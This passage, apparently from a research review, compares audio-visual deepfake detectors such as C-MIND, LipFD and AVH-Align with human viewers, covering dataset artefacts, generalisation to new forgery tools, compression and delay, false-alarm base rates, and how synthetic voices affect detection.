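The last part of the list lets even a weighted sum detect a mismatch. In the earlier example with an *m* and closed lips, the difference between the two numbers is 0 in both matched cases and 1 in both mismatched ones, so a threshold separates them. Comparing sound and picture before condensing the sequence also keeps a brief mismatch from getting lost in an average over the clip.

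Zong and colleagues trained C-MIND on 20,000 real and 20,000 fake clips and tested it on 320 real and 1,280 fake ones. Ten people aged 21 to 27 with good English also judged SyncSpeech clips. The published percentages are consistent with 320 human judgements per clip type.

| Clips | Called fake by viewers | Called fake by C-MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Spliced speech, different speaker | 86.6% | 95.6% |
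| Spliced speech, same speaker | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| Lip-sync forgery, different speaker | 37.2% | 95.0% |
| Lip-sync forgery, same speaker | 35.0% | 93.4% |

The ten viewers caught about 87% of the forgeries in which a spliced soundtrack didn't match the lips, within nine points of C-MIND, even though the clips lasted at most seven seconds. It made no real difference whether the voice was the speaker's own. When Wav2Lip had altered the mouth to match the soundtrack, viewers caught only about 36%, while C-MIND caught about 94%. This 58-point gap is too large to be explained by the small number of viewers.

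The 36% is better than guessing, because these viewers rarely called real clips fake and were about four times as likely to suspect a lip-sync forgery as a real clip (*d′* of about 1.0). On an equal mix of real clips and lip-sync forgeries, about 64% of their answers would be correct, compared with about 70% if they had no bias towards answering "real". Trusting the videos too much therefore lowered their accuracy, unlike in the 40-clip study.

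Zong and colleagues also average the results over the five types of clip, which gives 67.75% for viewers and 95.8% for C-MIND. Four of the five types are fakes, so someone who called every clip fake would score 80%, well above the viewers. Counting real and fake clips equally gives about 77% for viewers and 97% for C-MIND. Zong and colleagues treat the viewers' results as background, not as independent proof that the detector is better than people.

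### Whether synchrony explains the lead

Zong and colleagues also tested simpler versions of C-MIND, which help show what it relies on. The table averages each version's results over different-speaker and same-speaker forgeries. "Whole clip" means the version condensed the sound and the picture separately before combining them, so it could not compare them moment by moment.

| Version | Real clips called fake | Spliced speech caught | Lip-sync forgeries caught |
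|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face, whole clip | 18.8% | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| Lips, whole clip | 6.9% | 6.3% | 82.8% |
| Whole face, moment by moment | 54.1% | 59.1% | 58.0% |
| Lips, moment by moment, lists joined only | 0.6% | 92.7% | 88.6% |
| Lips, moment by moment, with product and difference | 1.9% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| The same, with pretrained encoders | 0.9% | 95.8% | 94.2% |

The whole-face versions barely distinguished real videos from fake ones. Zong and colleagues think that pose, expression and skin texture obscure the mouth's movements.

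The version with lips and whole clips flagged spliced soundtracks no more often than real clips, so it had evidently not learned to measure how well lips and voice match. It still caught 83% of the lip-sync forgeries, probably because it recognised something about the mouths that Wav2Lip generates. The full detector had the same forgeries in its training data and could have learned the same thing. Moment-by-moment comparison raised the share of lip-sync forgeries caught by about 11 points, but it accounted for nearly all of the full detector's ability to catch spliced speech.

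C-MIND therefore seems to measure synchrony, and the spliced clips are good evidence of this. Zong and colleagues sped up or slowed down some of the replacement speech by as much as 20% to make it fit, which might have left a detectable trace in the sound. But the whole-clip version received the same sound and detected no usable trace.

On those clips, though, people did nearly as well as C-MIND. Its large lead is on the lip-sync forgeries, where much of its success may come from recognising how one particular program moves the mouth. Zong and colleagues prefer to explain the result by small errors in articulation, but they accept that the program's mouth movements may also play a part.

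### Practice on the same kind of forgery

C-MIND's results on Video-Retalking, a lip-sync program it had not trained on, fit that explanation. It caught 519 of 627 forgeries (82.8%, with a 95% interval from 79.6% to 85.5%), and the share it missed was about three times as high as for Wav2Lip forgeries. Unfamiliar speakers had a much smaller effect, lowering its average on the main test from 97.3% to 94.4%.

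The reproduced SyncNet caught 80.2% of the Video-Retalking fakes, almost as many as C-MIND, but it also rejected most real clips. C-MIND's advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms. No viewers judged the Video-Retalking clips, so it is unknown how far behind people would have been.

The detectors in the 40-clip study had a similar advantage. They had trained on forgeries of 430 other celebrities made with the same face-swap, lip-sync and voice-cloning tools, though the training data included none of the 70 celebrities whose videos supplied the test clips. Viewers had to learn during the test what such forgeries look like.

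AVTENet's results on DFDC give some idea of how much its training on FakeAVCeleb helped. Without retraining, it had an AUC of 83.8% on DFDC clips with frontal faces. The first-round answers that Hashmi and colleagues collected from viewers on 40 frontal DFDC clips correspond to an AUC of about 64%, if the bell-curve assumption holds. AVTENet was probably still clearly better than the viewers on frontal faces, though not nearly perfect as it was on FakeAVCeleb. The comparison is rough because the viewers and the detector judged different selections of clips.

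Detectors do not always beat people. In an experiment described in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, about 1,900 people outperformed the algorithms on 70 short videos of a person talking. One of those algorithms had been right about 97% of the time on still images.

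## When do people match or beat detectors, and does combining the two help?

In four studies published in 2026, people matched or beat detectors on video. All the detectors used only the picture, so these studies don't show whether people would beat an audio-visual detector.

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the full report of the University of Florida experiment that Science News covered. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two video collections. DF40 is mostly frontal footage from YouTube, and CharadesDF is phone footage of people doing everyday things at home. For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues collected real clips of public speakers and used video generators to make similar ones from scratch. *Deepfake Synthesis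 vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used short clips of talking faces in its test.

| Study | Talking heads? | Did viewers hear sound? | People | Picture-only detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Yes | About half did | 63% correct | 49% and 39% correct |
| Postiglione and colleagues, DF40 | Mostly | Not reported | 74.3% correct | 61.0% correct on average |
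| Postiglione and colleagues, CharadesDF | Partly | Not reported | 78.4% correct | 53.7% correct on average |
| Shykula and colleagues | Yes | No | 52.6% of fakes and 76.0% of real clips correct | Best AUC 69.7% |
| Hasan and colleagues | Yes | No | AUC 93.1%, from averaged ratings | Best AUC 72.5% |

### Still faces and moving ones

The Florida students did better on video than on still images, while the detectors did far worse. On 200 portraits, half of them generated, 2,203 students were right 49% of the time and the better of two detectors was right 97% of the time. On 70 ten-second videos, 1,901 students recognised 75% of the real clips and caught 50% of the fakes, and their graded ratings gave an AUC of 67%. The better video detector caught 29 of the 35 fakes but also flagged 30 of the 35 real clips, so its verdicts did not separate real clips from fakes.

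Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, suggested in the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* that people find more cues in a video because "it's a richer context". That may be right, but the portrait and video tests differed in how the detectors were chosen as well as in movement. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues chose detectors for the portraits that were known to find the traces of that type of image generator. For the videos, which came from DFDC, they excluded detectors trained on DFDC. The detectors may therefore have done badly on the videos because the forgeries were unfamiliar.

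A different detector might have beaten the students. Without training on DFDC, the audio-visual detector AVTENet reached an AUC of 83.8% on other frontal DFDC clips, compared with the students' 67%.

The students' results don't show how much sound helped them, because Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report a combined score for the 897 who heard the soundtrack and the 1,004 who watched muted versions. The researchers had also removed clips with a replaced voice, so sound could reveal the remaining fakes only by failing to match the face.

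### Unfamiliar footage and unfamiliar forgeries

Postiglione and colleagues tested far more detectors, 95 in all. They trained 32 designs on each of three datasets, except for one combination that was impossible. For each of two collections, DF40 and CharadesDF, 100 people each judged 60 clips of about 30 seconds. DF40 contains face swaps, lip-sync forgeries and portrait animations. For CharadesDF, 100 volunteers filmed themselves following instructions, such as to drink from a mug, move around a room while speaking, or talk to the camera. The researchers then swapped the faces with a free program.

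The 61.0% for DF40 is an average over all the detectors, and someone choosing a detector would pick a better one. The detectors' scores had a standard deviation of 14.3 points, so one that was a standard deviation above the average would have scored about 75%, the same as the average viewer. The choice of detector made little difference on CharadesDF, where the standard deviation was only 4.3 points. Even a detector two standard deviations above the average would have scored about 62%, far below the viewers' 78.4%. This is the strongest evidence in the four studies that people can beat picture-only detectors, but much of it comes from clips that are not talking-head videos.

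In DF26, by contrast, every clip shows one person addressing a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Shykula and colleagues made the fakes with seven recent video generators, cut all clips to five seconds and removed the sound. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and called only 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they were more than twice as likely to suspect a generated clip as a real one. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance, but under the bell-curve assumption, the viewers' answers correspond to an AUC of about 71%, about the same as the best detector's 69.7%.

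The same viewers also judged clips from CelebDF++, a collection of older types of forgery. The table gives accuracy on an equal mix of real and fake clips. For the detectors, it assumes the threshold at which the share of fakes missed equals the share of real clips flagged as fake. Finding that threshold requires knowing which clips are fake, which slightly favours the detectors.

| Judge | CelebDF++ | DF26 |
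|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| GenD-PE (best detector on DF26) | 83.1% | 64.1% |
| DFD-FCG (best detector on CelebDF++) | 87.7% | 50.1% |

The detectors clearly outperformed people on the older forgeries but lost that lead on the new ones. All of them had trained on FaceForensics++, which dates from 2019. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from a single recent generator and tested it on the two kinds of scene left out of training. Its average AUC across all the generators rose from 76.0% to 82.3%. Retraining on a different generator's clips instead lowered it to 72.3%. Newer training data can therefore restore some of the lead, but not reliably.

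### Averaged viewers against single detectors

Hasan and colleagues found by far the largest lead for people, but they compared individual detectors with groups of viewers. Each of 271 people rated 20 silent, five-second clips from a pool of 320, so each clip received about 17 ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings for each clip and calculated the viewers' AUC of 93.1% from those averages. They scored each of the ten detectors, published between 2018 and 2023, separately.

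Averaging people's judgements raises the AUC considerably. When Postiglione and colleagues averaged about six viewers per DF40 clip, it rose from 82.3% to 95.2%, a gain of 13 points. In *Warning*, a study of synthetic speech, averaging listeners raised it from 73.8% to 95.5%, a gain of 22 points. If averaging contributed similar gains to the 93.1%, a single viewer would score roughly 71% to 80%, somewhere between level with the best detector and moderately ahead of it.

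The short clips may also have lowered the detectors' scores. The highest average AUC of any detector was 83.2% on full-length videos and 72.5% on five-second clips. One detector, Xception, went from 43.6% on the clips to 87.7% on the full-length videos for forgeries made by a program called AniFaceDiff. The two tests used different numbers of videos. Nobody watched the full-length ones, so it is unclear whether people would have improved as much.

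### Why people and detectors make different mistakes

People can judge whether a scene is plausible, but a detector that examines faces lacks the evidence to do so. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), a study of 15,016 people, compared viewers with a leading picture-based detector. Some viewers asked themselves whether Kim Jong-un would really say the words in a clip, according to Input's *Are humans better than AI at detecting deepfakes*.

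People also seem to rely on how they normally perceive faces. In Groh and colleagues' study, disrupting that perception, for example by turning the video upside down, made viewers less accurate but mostly did not affect the detector. Viewers did worse on dark and blurry clips, while the detector did worse on clips with unusual camera angles and zoom.

Postiglione and colleagues measured 20 properties of their clips to look for such differences. Viewers and detectors both did better on larger faces. On DF40, viewers' accuracy rose from about 67% on clips with the smallest faces to 87% on those with the largest, and the detectors' accuracy rose from about 61% to 69%. Visual noise lowered the detectors' accuracy on both collections but the viewers' only on DF40, and colour balance affected only the detectors. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, higher resolution added more than 8 points to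 the AUC of the viewers and of Xception, but two other detectors did worse on the higher-resolution clips.

Together, the 20 properties explained at most 14% of the variation in accuracy between clips, so most of what makes a clip difficult remains unknown. One published difference is also doubtful. Exaggerated facial expressions appeared to mislead people and help detectors on CharadesDF, but the software that rated the expressions scored almost every clip zero, so the effect must depend on a handful of clips.

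On CharadesDF, detectors confidently labelled real videos as fake, while people confidently labelled fakes as real. Postiglione and colleagues suspect that detectors mistake compression traces, which appear in both real and forged videos, for signs of forgery, but they did not measure compression directly. In Hashmi and colleagues' 40-clip test, however, where the forgeries were familiar, the best detectors did not label any real videos as fake.

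Whether people or detectors do better also depends on the type of forgery. In DF26, viewers caught only 25.2% of the clips that the generator LTX 2.3 had made from a real video's first frame. They called 24.0% of real clips fake, so they effectively couldn't tell these forgeries from real videos. The nine detectors had AUCs of 61% to 84% on the same generator. Viewers did much better on Grok Imagine, catching 76.5% of its clips, while eight of the nine detectors had AUCs below 50%. In a comparison on 120 DFDC clips, *Deepfake detection* (2020) had already found that algorithms struggled with some fakes that people found very easy.

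Human and detector judgements are somewhat related, though. In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026), the verdicts of viewers and of a model of facial motion correlated moderately (0.33) across 40 clips. Two judges who are both often right will agree to some extent, so this correlation doesn't necessarily mean that viewers and the model make the same mistakes.

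### Pooling people and detectors

Combining people and detectors is worthwhile because they make different mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues averaged the viewers' scores for each clip, giving more weight to viewers who had been accurate on other clips, and did the same for the detectors. They then averaged the two results with equal weight.

| Judge | Accuracy on DF40 | Accuracy on CharadesDF |
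|---|---|---|
| Single viewer | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Single detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Pooled viewers | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Pooled detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Viewers and detectors together | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Most of the improvement over a single viewer comes from asking several people. Adding the detectors raised accuracy by another five points on DF40 but made no difference on CharadesDF, where the detectors were poor. Setting the weights requires knowing the right answers for similar clips. The gain on DF40 doesn't depend on the weights, though, since with plain averages accuracy still rose from 88.1% for viewers alone to 92.5% for viewers and detectors together.

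Pooling people's judgements does not always work so well. In Soprano and colleagues' study, majority votes on AV-Deepfake1M raised the share of missed fakes. A detector would be most useful on clips that most viewers get wrong, provided it did not make the same mistakes.

Postiglione and colleagues argue that people and detectors fail independently. They counted a failure as extreme if a group's pooled score was more than 0.7 away from the truth, and no clip produced an extreme failure in both groups. But extreme failures were rare, with 19 for viewers and 1 for detectors on DF40, and 8 and 7 on CharadesDF. With so few, an overlap would be unlikely by chance, so its absence is weak evidence of independence. The combined score had no extreme failures either, partly because averaging reduces a large error made by only one group. If one group is off by 0.9 and the other by 0.3, their average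 is off by only 0.6.

Combining viewers and detectors with a poor rule can lower accuracy. When Postiglione and colleagues used the highest score from any viewer or detector, accuracy fell to about 50%, because almost every clip got a high fake score from at least one of them. Combining yes-or-no votes instead of graded scores gave 59.7% on CharadesDF, compared with 89.7% for the viewers' votes alone. Graded scores let confident viewers outweigh detectors with uncertain scores, but yes-or-no votes discard those differences in confidence.

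### Showing viewers the detector's verdict

In practice, one person often has to decide whether to believe a detector's result. Groh and colleagues tested this with 9,492 people, who judged single clips, then saw the detector's estimate of the chance that the clip was fake and could revise their answer. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. Groh and colleagues conclude that people with the detector's help were more accurate than people or the detector alone.

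It is less clear that a single viewer with the detector's help beat the detector alone. *Diverse Misinformation* gives the detector's accuracy as 65% and the viewers' as 66%, so about half of the viewers should have beaten it. But Input reported that only 13% to 37% did on single clips. The 65% probably comes from the original DFDC competition, where the winning detector had about that accuracy, and the detector must have done better on the clips people saw. It may have done as well alone as the average viewer did with its help.

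Viewers mostly kept their own opinion after seeing the detector's estimate. They revised their answers 24% of the time and switched between "real" and "fake" 12% of the time. This limited how much a detector could help or mislead them, but seeing a wrong estimate still often made them less accurate.

On CharadesDF, a typical viewer who always deferred to a typical detector would fall from 78% accuracy to 54%. If the two make independent errors, then out of 100 clips, both would be right about 42, both wrong about 10, only the viewer right about 36, and only the detector right about 12. Deferring would therefore correct about 12 of the viewer's mistakes and add about 36 new ones. A viewer who could always tell which of the two was right would reach 90%.

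Confidence helps somewhat in choosing between a viewer's verdict and a detector's. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, the CharadesDF viewers' confidence averaged 0.90 when they were right and 0.77 when they were wrong, while the detectors' averaged 0.82 and 0.80. On footage like this, a viewer's low confidence is a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong, but a detector's confidence barely distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones.

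## Does the accuracy hold on new forgeries and in everyday use?

A detector can learn to separate fake videos from real ones by a quirk of its training collection that has nothing to do with forgery. If the test videos share that quirk, the detector will score highly, but the score will be little evidence of how accurate it is on videos from other sources.

### A silence at the start of the fakes

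Smeu and colleagues found such a quirk in FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M. The fake videos in both collections start with about 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, which is shorter than a single video frame at 25 frames per second and too brief for viewers to notice. Using this silence alone to identify fakes gave an AUC of 98.4% on FakeAVCeleb and 98.2% on AV-Deepfake1M. When the researchers trimmed the silence, these figures fell to 54.8% and 50.6%.

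Trimming also lowered the AUC of MDS, the detector from *Not made for each other*, from 99.2% to 54.9%, even though MDS is supposed to compare sound with picture. Training adjusts a network to reduce its mistakes on the labelled examples. If the first instant of sound nearly always gives the right answer, also learning how lips move reduces those mistakes very little.

The silence may explain why the sound-only version of Anshul and colleagues' detector did suspiciously well on FakeAVCeleb, where nearly half of the fakes keep their real speech. If Smeu and colleagues' test had the usual mix of fakes, an AUC of 98.4% means that the silence also comes before the real speech in these fakes, perhaps because the forgery software added it when saving the new file.

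The comparisons with human viewers on FakeAVCeleb are also open to doubt, since detectors that use the soundtrack may have had a clue, the silence, that people could not hear. But this can't explain all of the detectors' lead over viewers, because LipForensics uses only the picture and still got 37 of the 40 clips right, while viewers averaged about 25.

AVAD and AVH-Align, which learn only from real videos, performed almost as well after the opening silence was removed, since nothing in their training data links that silence with forgery. The effect of the silence also depends on what a detector learns from real videos. AVH-Align learns to match each moment of sound to the right video frame, and a brief silence doesn't help with that. A detector that instead learned what normal soundtracks sound like might still flag the silence as abnormal, which would raise its score even though it had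 never seen a fake.

A detector that relied on silence could even mistake real recordings for fakes, and fakes for real ones, in another dataset. In ASVspoof 2019, a collection of speech recordings, real speech has longer silences at the beginning and end than fake speech, according to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026). The 2021 ASVspoof challenge included hidden tests with the silent stretches removed. The best systems did worse on them, and their performance dropped more for text-to-speech than for converted voices. Text-to-speech tends to contain less silence than natural speech, so removing every pause can also remove a real sign of synthesis, which may explain some of the drop.

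### Webcam recordings of 500 people

Trimming a soundtrack removes one known quirk, but a detector may depend on others. Researchers can check this by testing it on videos that other people made using different methods. For *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid paid 500 people in the United States to film themselves talking, on their own equipment. They paired people who looked alike to make the face swaps more convincing, and produced fakes with 14 video engines and three voice-cloning services. The collection has more than 50 hours each of real and fake video.

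They tested published detectors on the detectors' own test data, then on DeepSpeak, and then on DeepSpeak again after training the detectors on it. Each cell gives the share of real items correctly labelled real, followed by the share of fakes caught.

| Detector | Uses | Its own data | DeepSpeak, no retraining | DeepSpeak, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipFD | Sound and picture | 97.9% / 69.1% | 98.8% / 3.5% | 71.8% / 77.1% |
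| GenConViT (ED version) | Picture | 57.3% / 98.2% | 88.5% / 39.1% | 90.5% / 90.7% |
| FreqNet | Picture | 97.1% / 88.3% | 65.3% / 15.4% | 77.3% / 69.9% |
| AASIST | Sound | 99.5% / 99.5% | 60.1% / 60.2% | 98.8% / 98.8% |

LipFD, the detector introduced in *Lips Are Lying*, looks for misalignment between voice and lips. Used as published, it labelled nearly every DeepSpeak video as real and missed 96.5% of the fakes. This doesn't prove that its scores were uninformative, because the fakes may have scored slightly higher than the real videos while staying below the threshold.

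Retraining on DeepSpeak improved every detector in the table on that collection, but LipFD then called 92.7% of the real videos in its original collection fake. Barrington and colleagues also tried starting from the published version of LipFD and training it further. They describe its performance on the two collections as comparable, with an F1 score of about 0.7 on each. F1 combines precision with the share of fakes caught, and a detector that calls everything fake scores 0.67 on a balanced test. This version of LipFD was close to doing that, since it flagged 97.2% of the real videos in its original collection and 71.8% of those in DeepSpeak. Barrington and colleagues mention the strong bias towards "fake".

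They also tested the method that compares a transcript of the sound with one from lip-reading. It correctly classified 65.5% of 2,963 real videos and 67.9% of 2,953 fakes, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.9. Hashmi and colleagues' viewers had a *d′* of 0.7 in their first round on FakeAVCeleb, so the method's performance was not far from that of ordinary viewers, although on different clips. Its accuracy ranged from 43.4% to 99.0% depending on the type of forgery.

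### Leaving one forgery tool out of the training

DeepSpeak changes the speakers, cameras and forgery tools at once, so it can't show which change lowers accuracy. In *TalkingHeadBench*, Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of new speakers from that of new tools. They animated portraits with six research programs, discarded about 63% of the results because they had visible faults or were too easy for detectors, and kept 2,994 fakes, including some from two further generators. They then trained seven detectors on fakes from either all six programs or only five, and tested them on the sixth.

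LipFD was the only one of the seven that used sound. The table shows how it did on speakers it had not seen in training. "Caught" is the share of fakes detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of real videos.

| Program tested | In training: AUC | In training: caught | Left out: AUC | Left out: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AniPortrait, driven by sound | 98% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| AniPortrait, driven by video | 99% | 74% | 98% | 71% |
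| Hallo | 98% | 72% | 98% | 72% |
| Hallo2 | 99% | 83% | 89% | 57% |
| LivePortrait | 98% | 84% | 98% | 77% |
| EMOPortraits | 99% | 78% | 91% | 30% |

LipFD detected fakes from four of the six programs well. Its results for the two AniPortrait versions and Hallo are less impressive because the training data still included fakes from a closely related program. The same was true of Hallo2, yet LipFD caught far fewer of its fakes. EMOPortraits was the hardest program for the detectors overall. Its fakes often have distortions around the neck, which are uncommon in fakes from the other programs.

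New speakers made little difference. When the program was unfamiliar, LipFD caught an average of 62% of the fakes with familiar speakers and 63% with new ones. Zong and colleagues likewise found that C-MIND's performance fell much more with an unfamiliar lip-sync program than with unfamiliar speakers.

TALL, which uses only the picture, was the best detector overall, but it had the same weakness. At the same 1% false alarm rate, it caught 98% of the EMOPortraits fakes when its training included that program and 48% when it didn't. The second version missed 72 of the 188 fakes that the first had flagged with at least 90% confidence. Xiong and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture influenced TALL's mistakes and found that it often responded to the background, even when the face gave useful clues.

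The results were better on the two further generators. TALL and AltFreezing, another picture-only detector, kept high accuracy without any training on either generator's output. There were only 66 fakes from one and 10 from the other, so these results are mildly encouraging at best.

### Fakes of the same people

Wu and colleagues ran 17 published detectors on FairTalking-Bench, a harder test, without retraining them, and 15 had AUCs below 72%. LipFD scored 46.5%, slightly worse than guessing. SBI, a picture-only detector trained on simulated fakes, scored highest at 81.0%.

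Wu and colleagues then trained four picture-only detectors on their own data, and all four reached AUCs above 99% on the standard test. However, the fakes in that test show different people from the real videos, because the real clips come from video collections and the fakes start from portraits in FFHQ, a collection of photographs. They therefore made a second set of fakes, each showing the same person as a real video and using the same speech. They compared this set with one that used the same real videos and speech but other people's faces.

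| Detector | AUC, fakes of other people | AUC, fakes of the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.95% | 46.24% |
| FTCN | 97.97% | 42.20% |
| TALL | 99.91% | 46.44% |
| Adapter | 98.54% | 54.54% |

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with new recordings of 126 volunteers, and the AUCs were between 38% and 50%. They think the detectors had learned to recognise which people appear in fakes. That is plausible, but the starting images changed along with the people, so a detector that had learned the particular sharpness and framing of FFHQ photographs would fail in the same way. Either way, what the detectors had learned would not help against an impersonator, who fakes someone who also appears in genuine footage.

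A synchrony check compares the lips and voice within one clip, so the speaker's identity should matter much less. Wu and colleagues didn't include one in this test, so that remains a prediction.

They also found that detectors trained on the output of a single diffusion generator caught only 5% to 26% of the fakes made by Float, at a 1% false alarm rate. Float, one of their eight generators, uses a newer technique called flow matching. The four detectors were trained on portraits animated with English speech, and their AUCs dropped to between 86% and 97% for Chinese speech and between 81% and 89% for Spanish.

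Very few of these tests on unfamiliar material involve detectors that use sound. LipFD appears in all three collections and performs poorly. Its failures alone don't discredit the whole approach, especially since AVH-Align and Wei's detector, AVPF, did much better on some unfamiliar collections. But the evidence gives no reason to think that adding sound prevents a detector's accuracy from falling on new forgeries. In DF26, human viewers' accuracy also fell on recent generators, though less than that of the best older detectors.

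### Compression, noise, hidden mouths and delay

Videos lose quality on their way to a viewer. Platforms compress them again, people talk in noisy rooms, and calls lag.

Compression has received the most attention, and it can severely weaken picture-only detectors. Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026), in *SynthForensics*, tested detectors on 20,445 fully generated videos of people. The face-based detectors had AUCs 27 points lower on average than on FaceForensics++, and aggressive compression lowered them by another 23 points.

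Synchrony checks seem to withstand compression better than picture checks. In Shahzad and colleagues' tests of lip-sync forgeries, heavy compression hardly affected the synchrony branch but left the picture branches at chance. Compression blurs fine texture first, while mouth movements are larger and probably stay measurable for longer. But after training on heavily compressed video, the synchrony check had an AUC of only 66% across FakeAVCeleb. Compression is not the only cause of that low score, because the collection includes many face swaps, on which the check scores only about 70% anyway.

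Wei compared AVH-Align with AVPF on 500 AV-Deepfake1M videos under JPEG compression, blur, noise, pixelation and inverted colours, all of which damage the picture but not the soundtrack. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test C-MIND under compression, at lower resolution or with background noise.

Measurements of how background noise affects a pure synchrony score are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026), whose detector compares lip motion with head pose and was tested on damaged sound and pictures. At the middle of five severity levels, the detector still had an AUC of 98.5% with noise in the picture and 99.6% with compression.

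One of those tests covers blocks of the picture, which is the closest thing to a test of hidden mouths, though not a very close one. A microphone or a hand can hide the mouth for several seconds, and there seems to be no published measurement of how that affects a synchrony score. A detector that kept comparing the voice with a picture of a hand would probably find no match and flag a genuine speaker. It would be safer to skip those frames and report that it had less evidence.

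SyncNet and SpeechForensics can correct a steady delay between sound and picture if it falls within their search range. AVH-Align does not search for a delay and is trained to score the matching frame above its close neighbours, so even a short steady delay should make a genuine video look mismatched.

On a live call, the delay can also change from moment to moment, and then a search for one best offset doesn't fully help. Suppose matched speech has an average similarity of 0.65 and mismatched speech 0.1, roughly as in the invented matrix used earlier. If the delay jumps once, halfway through the clip, the best single offset fits only half of it:

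(0.65 + 0.1) / 2 ≈ 0.38.

If a genuine call has three equal stretches, each with a different delay between sound and picture, the best single offset fits only a third of the clip and the score is about 0.28. SpeechForensics separates real from fake at about 0.3, so it would label the call a forgery. Letting the offset vary is harder to use as a fix because Liang and colleagues think an unsteady delay is typical of fakes.

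No published test appears to have measured synchrony scores over real connections with a changing delay. The closest is *LAVA* (2026), which covers shifted and time-stretched sound but relies on watermarks, hidden marks in the sound and picture that reveal later tampering. Earlier watermarking schemes assume that sound and picture stay in step, but they often don't after compression or a delay. *LAVA*'s results do not show how a detector without watermarks would perform.

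### Looking for 100 fakes among 10,000 videos

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and has a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 95 fakes. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real videos, which is 495. Of the 590 flagged videos, only 95 are fake, or 16%. In general,

share of flagged videos that are fake = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

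where *p* is the share of fakes among all videos, *c* the share of fakes caught and *f* the false alarm rate. For at least half of the flags to be right, *f* can't exceed *pc*/(1 − *p*). With one fake in a hundred and 95% of them caught, the limit is 0.96%. With one fake in a thousand, it is about 0.1%.

AUC barely reflects how a detector performs at false alarm rates up to 1%. Those rates take up only a hundredth of the curve's width, so they can contribute at most one percentage point to the area. A detector could catch no fakes at those rates and still have an AUC close to 99%.

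Xiong and colleagues' results for LipFD on EMOPortraits show how misleading AUC can be. LipFD's AUC was 99% when its training data included fakes made with EMOPortraits and 91% when it didn't, which still sounds respectable. The next table applies the published catch rates to the 10,000 videos, assuming all 100 fakes came from EMOPortraits.

| EMOPortraits in training? | False alarm rate | Fakes caught | Real videos flagged | Share of flags that are right |
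|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1% | 78 | 99 | 44% |
| No | 1% | 30 | 99 | 23% |
| Yes | 0.1% | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| No | 0.1% | 14 | 10 | 59% |

At the stricter threshold, most of the flags are right even for the unfamiliar program, but 86 of the 100 fakes get through.

A strict threshold can also reveal differences between groups. Wu and colleagues found that the detector FTCN caught about 89% of the fakes of both men and women at a 1% false alarm rate. At a 0.1% rate, it caught 43% of the fakes of men and 31% of the fakes of women.

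Measuring a very low false alarm rate requires many real videos. Wu and colleagues used 291 to set the thresholds for FTCN. Since 0.1% of 291 is less than one video, their threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate is one that flagged none of the real videos. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, ten times the nominal figure.

A detector's false alarm rate may also change on other footage. After training on DeepSpeak, LipFD flagged 28% of the real videos in that dataset as fake, and 93% of those in its original collection. Anyone running a detector has to measure its false alarms on the kind of video it will receive, and measure them again when that changes.

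A platform could have people review the flagged videos. Suppose the reviewers judged as well as the hearing viewers in Pasternak and colleagues' study, and their mistakes were independent of the detector's. Of the 590 videos flagged in the first example, they would correctly judge about 83 to be fake and wrongly judge about 55 real ones to be fake, so 60% of the videos they judged fake would be fake. If they judged as well as Hashmi and colleagues' viewers did in their first round on FakeAVCeleb, that share would be 29%, and they would mistake about half of the fakes the detector had found for real videos.

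## What happens when a synthetic voice replaces the original soundtrack?

Many audio-visual detectors look for forged lips that don't quite match a genuine voice. If a forger also replaces the voice and makes the new voice and lips match, that mismatch may disappear, and the detector might do no better than one that uses only the picture. But a synthetic voice could also give a detector more to find. Speech synthesis can leave traces in the sound, and lip-sync software usually learns from natural speech, so it may move the mouth less accurately to a synthetic voice.

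### What the two arguments predict

The two arguments differ mainly on whether forged pictures are harder to detect with a synthetic voice, as the worry implies, or with a real one, as the opposing argument implies.

| Picture | Sound | If the worry is right | If the opposing argument is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Nothing to detect | Nothing to detect |
| Real | Synthetic | Easy with text-to-speech, whose timing doesn't follow the lips; hard with voice conversion, which keeps the timing | Detectable either way, from traces in the sound |
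| Forged | Real | Easier, because the new lips did not produce this voice | Harder, because the sound has no traces and guides the lips well |
| Forged | Synthetic | Harder, because voice and lips fit each other | Easier, because both channels have traces and the lips may fit less well |

A forger usually makes a lip-sync forgery in two steps, using one program for the voice and another to fit the lips to it. The second program receives a finished soundtrack whether the voice is real or cloned, so there is no obvious reason why the lips should fit a cloned voice better. A closer fit is more plausible when one model generates sound and picture together, because it could adjust each to the other.

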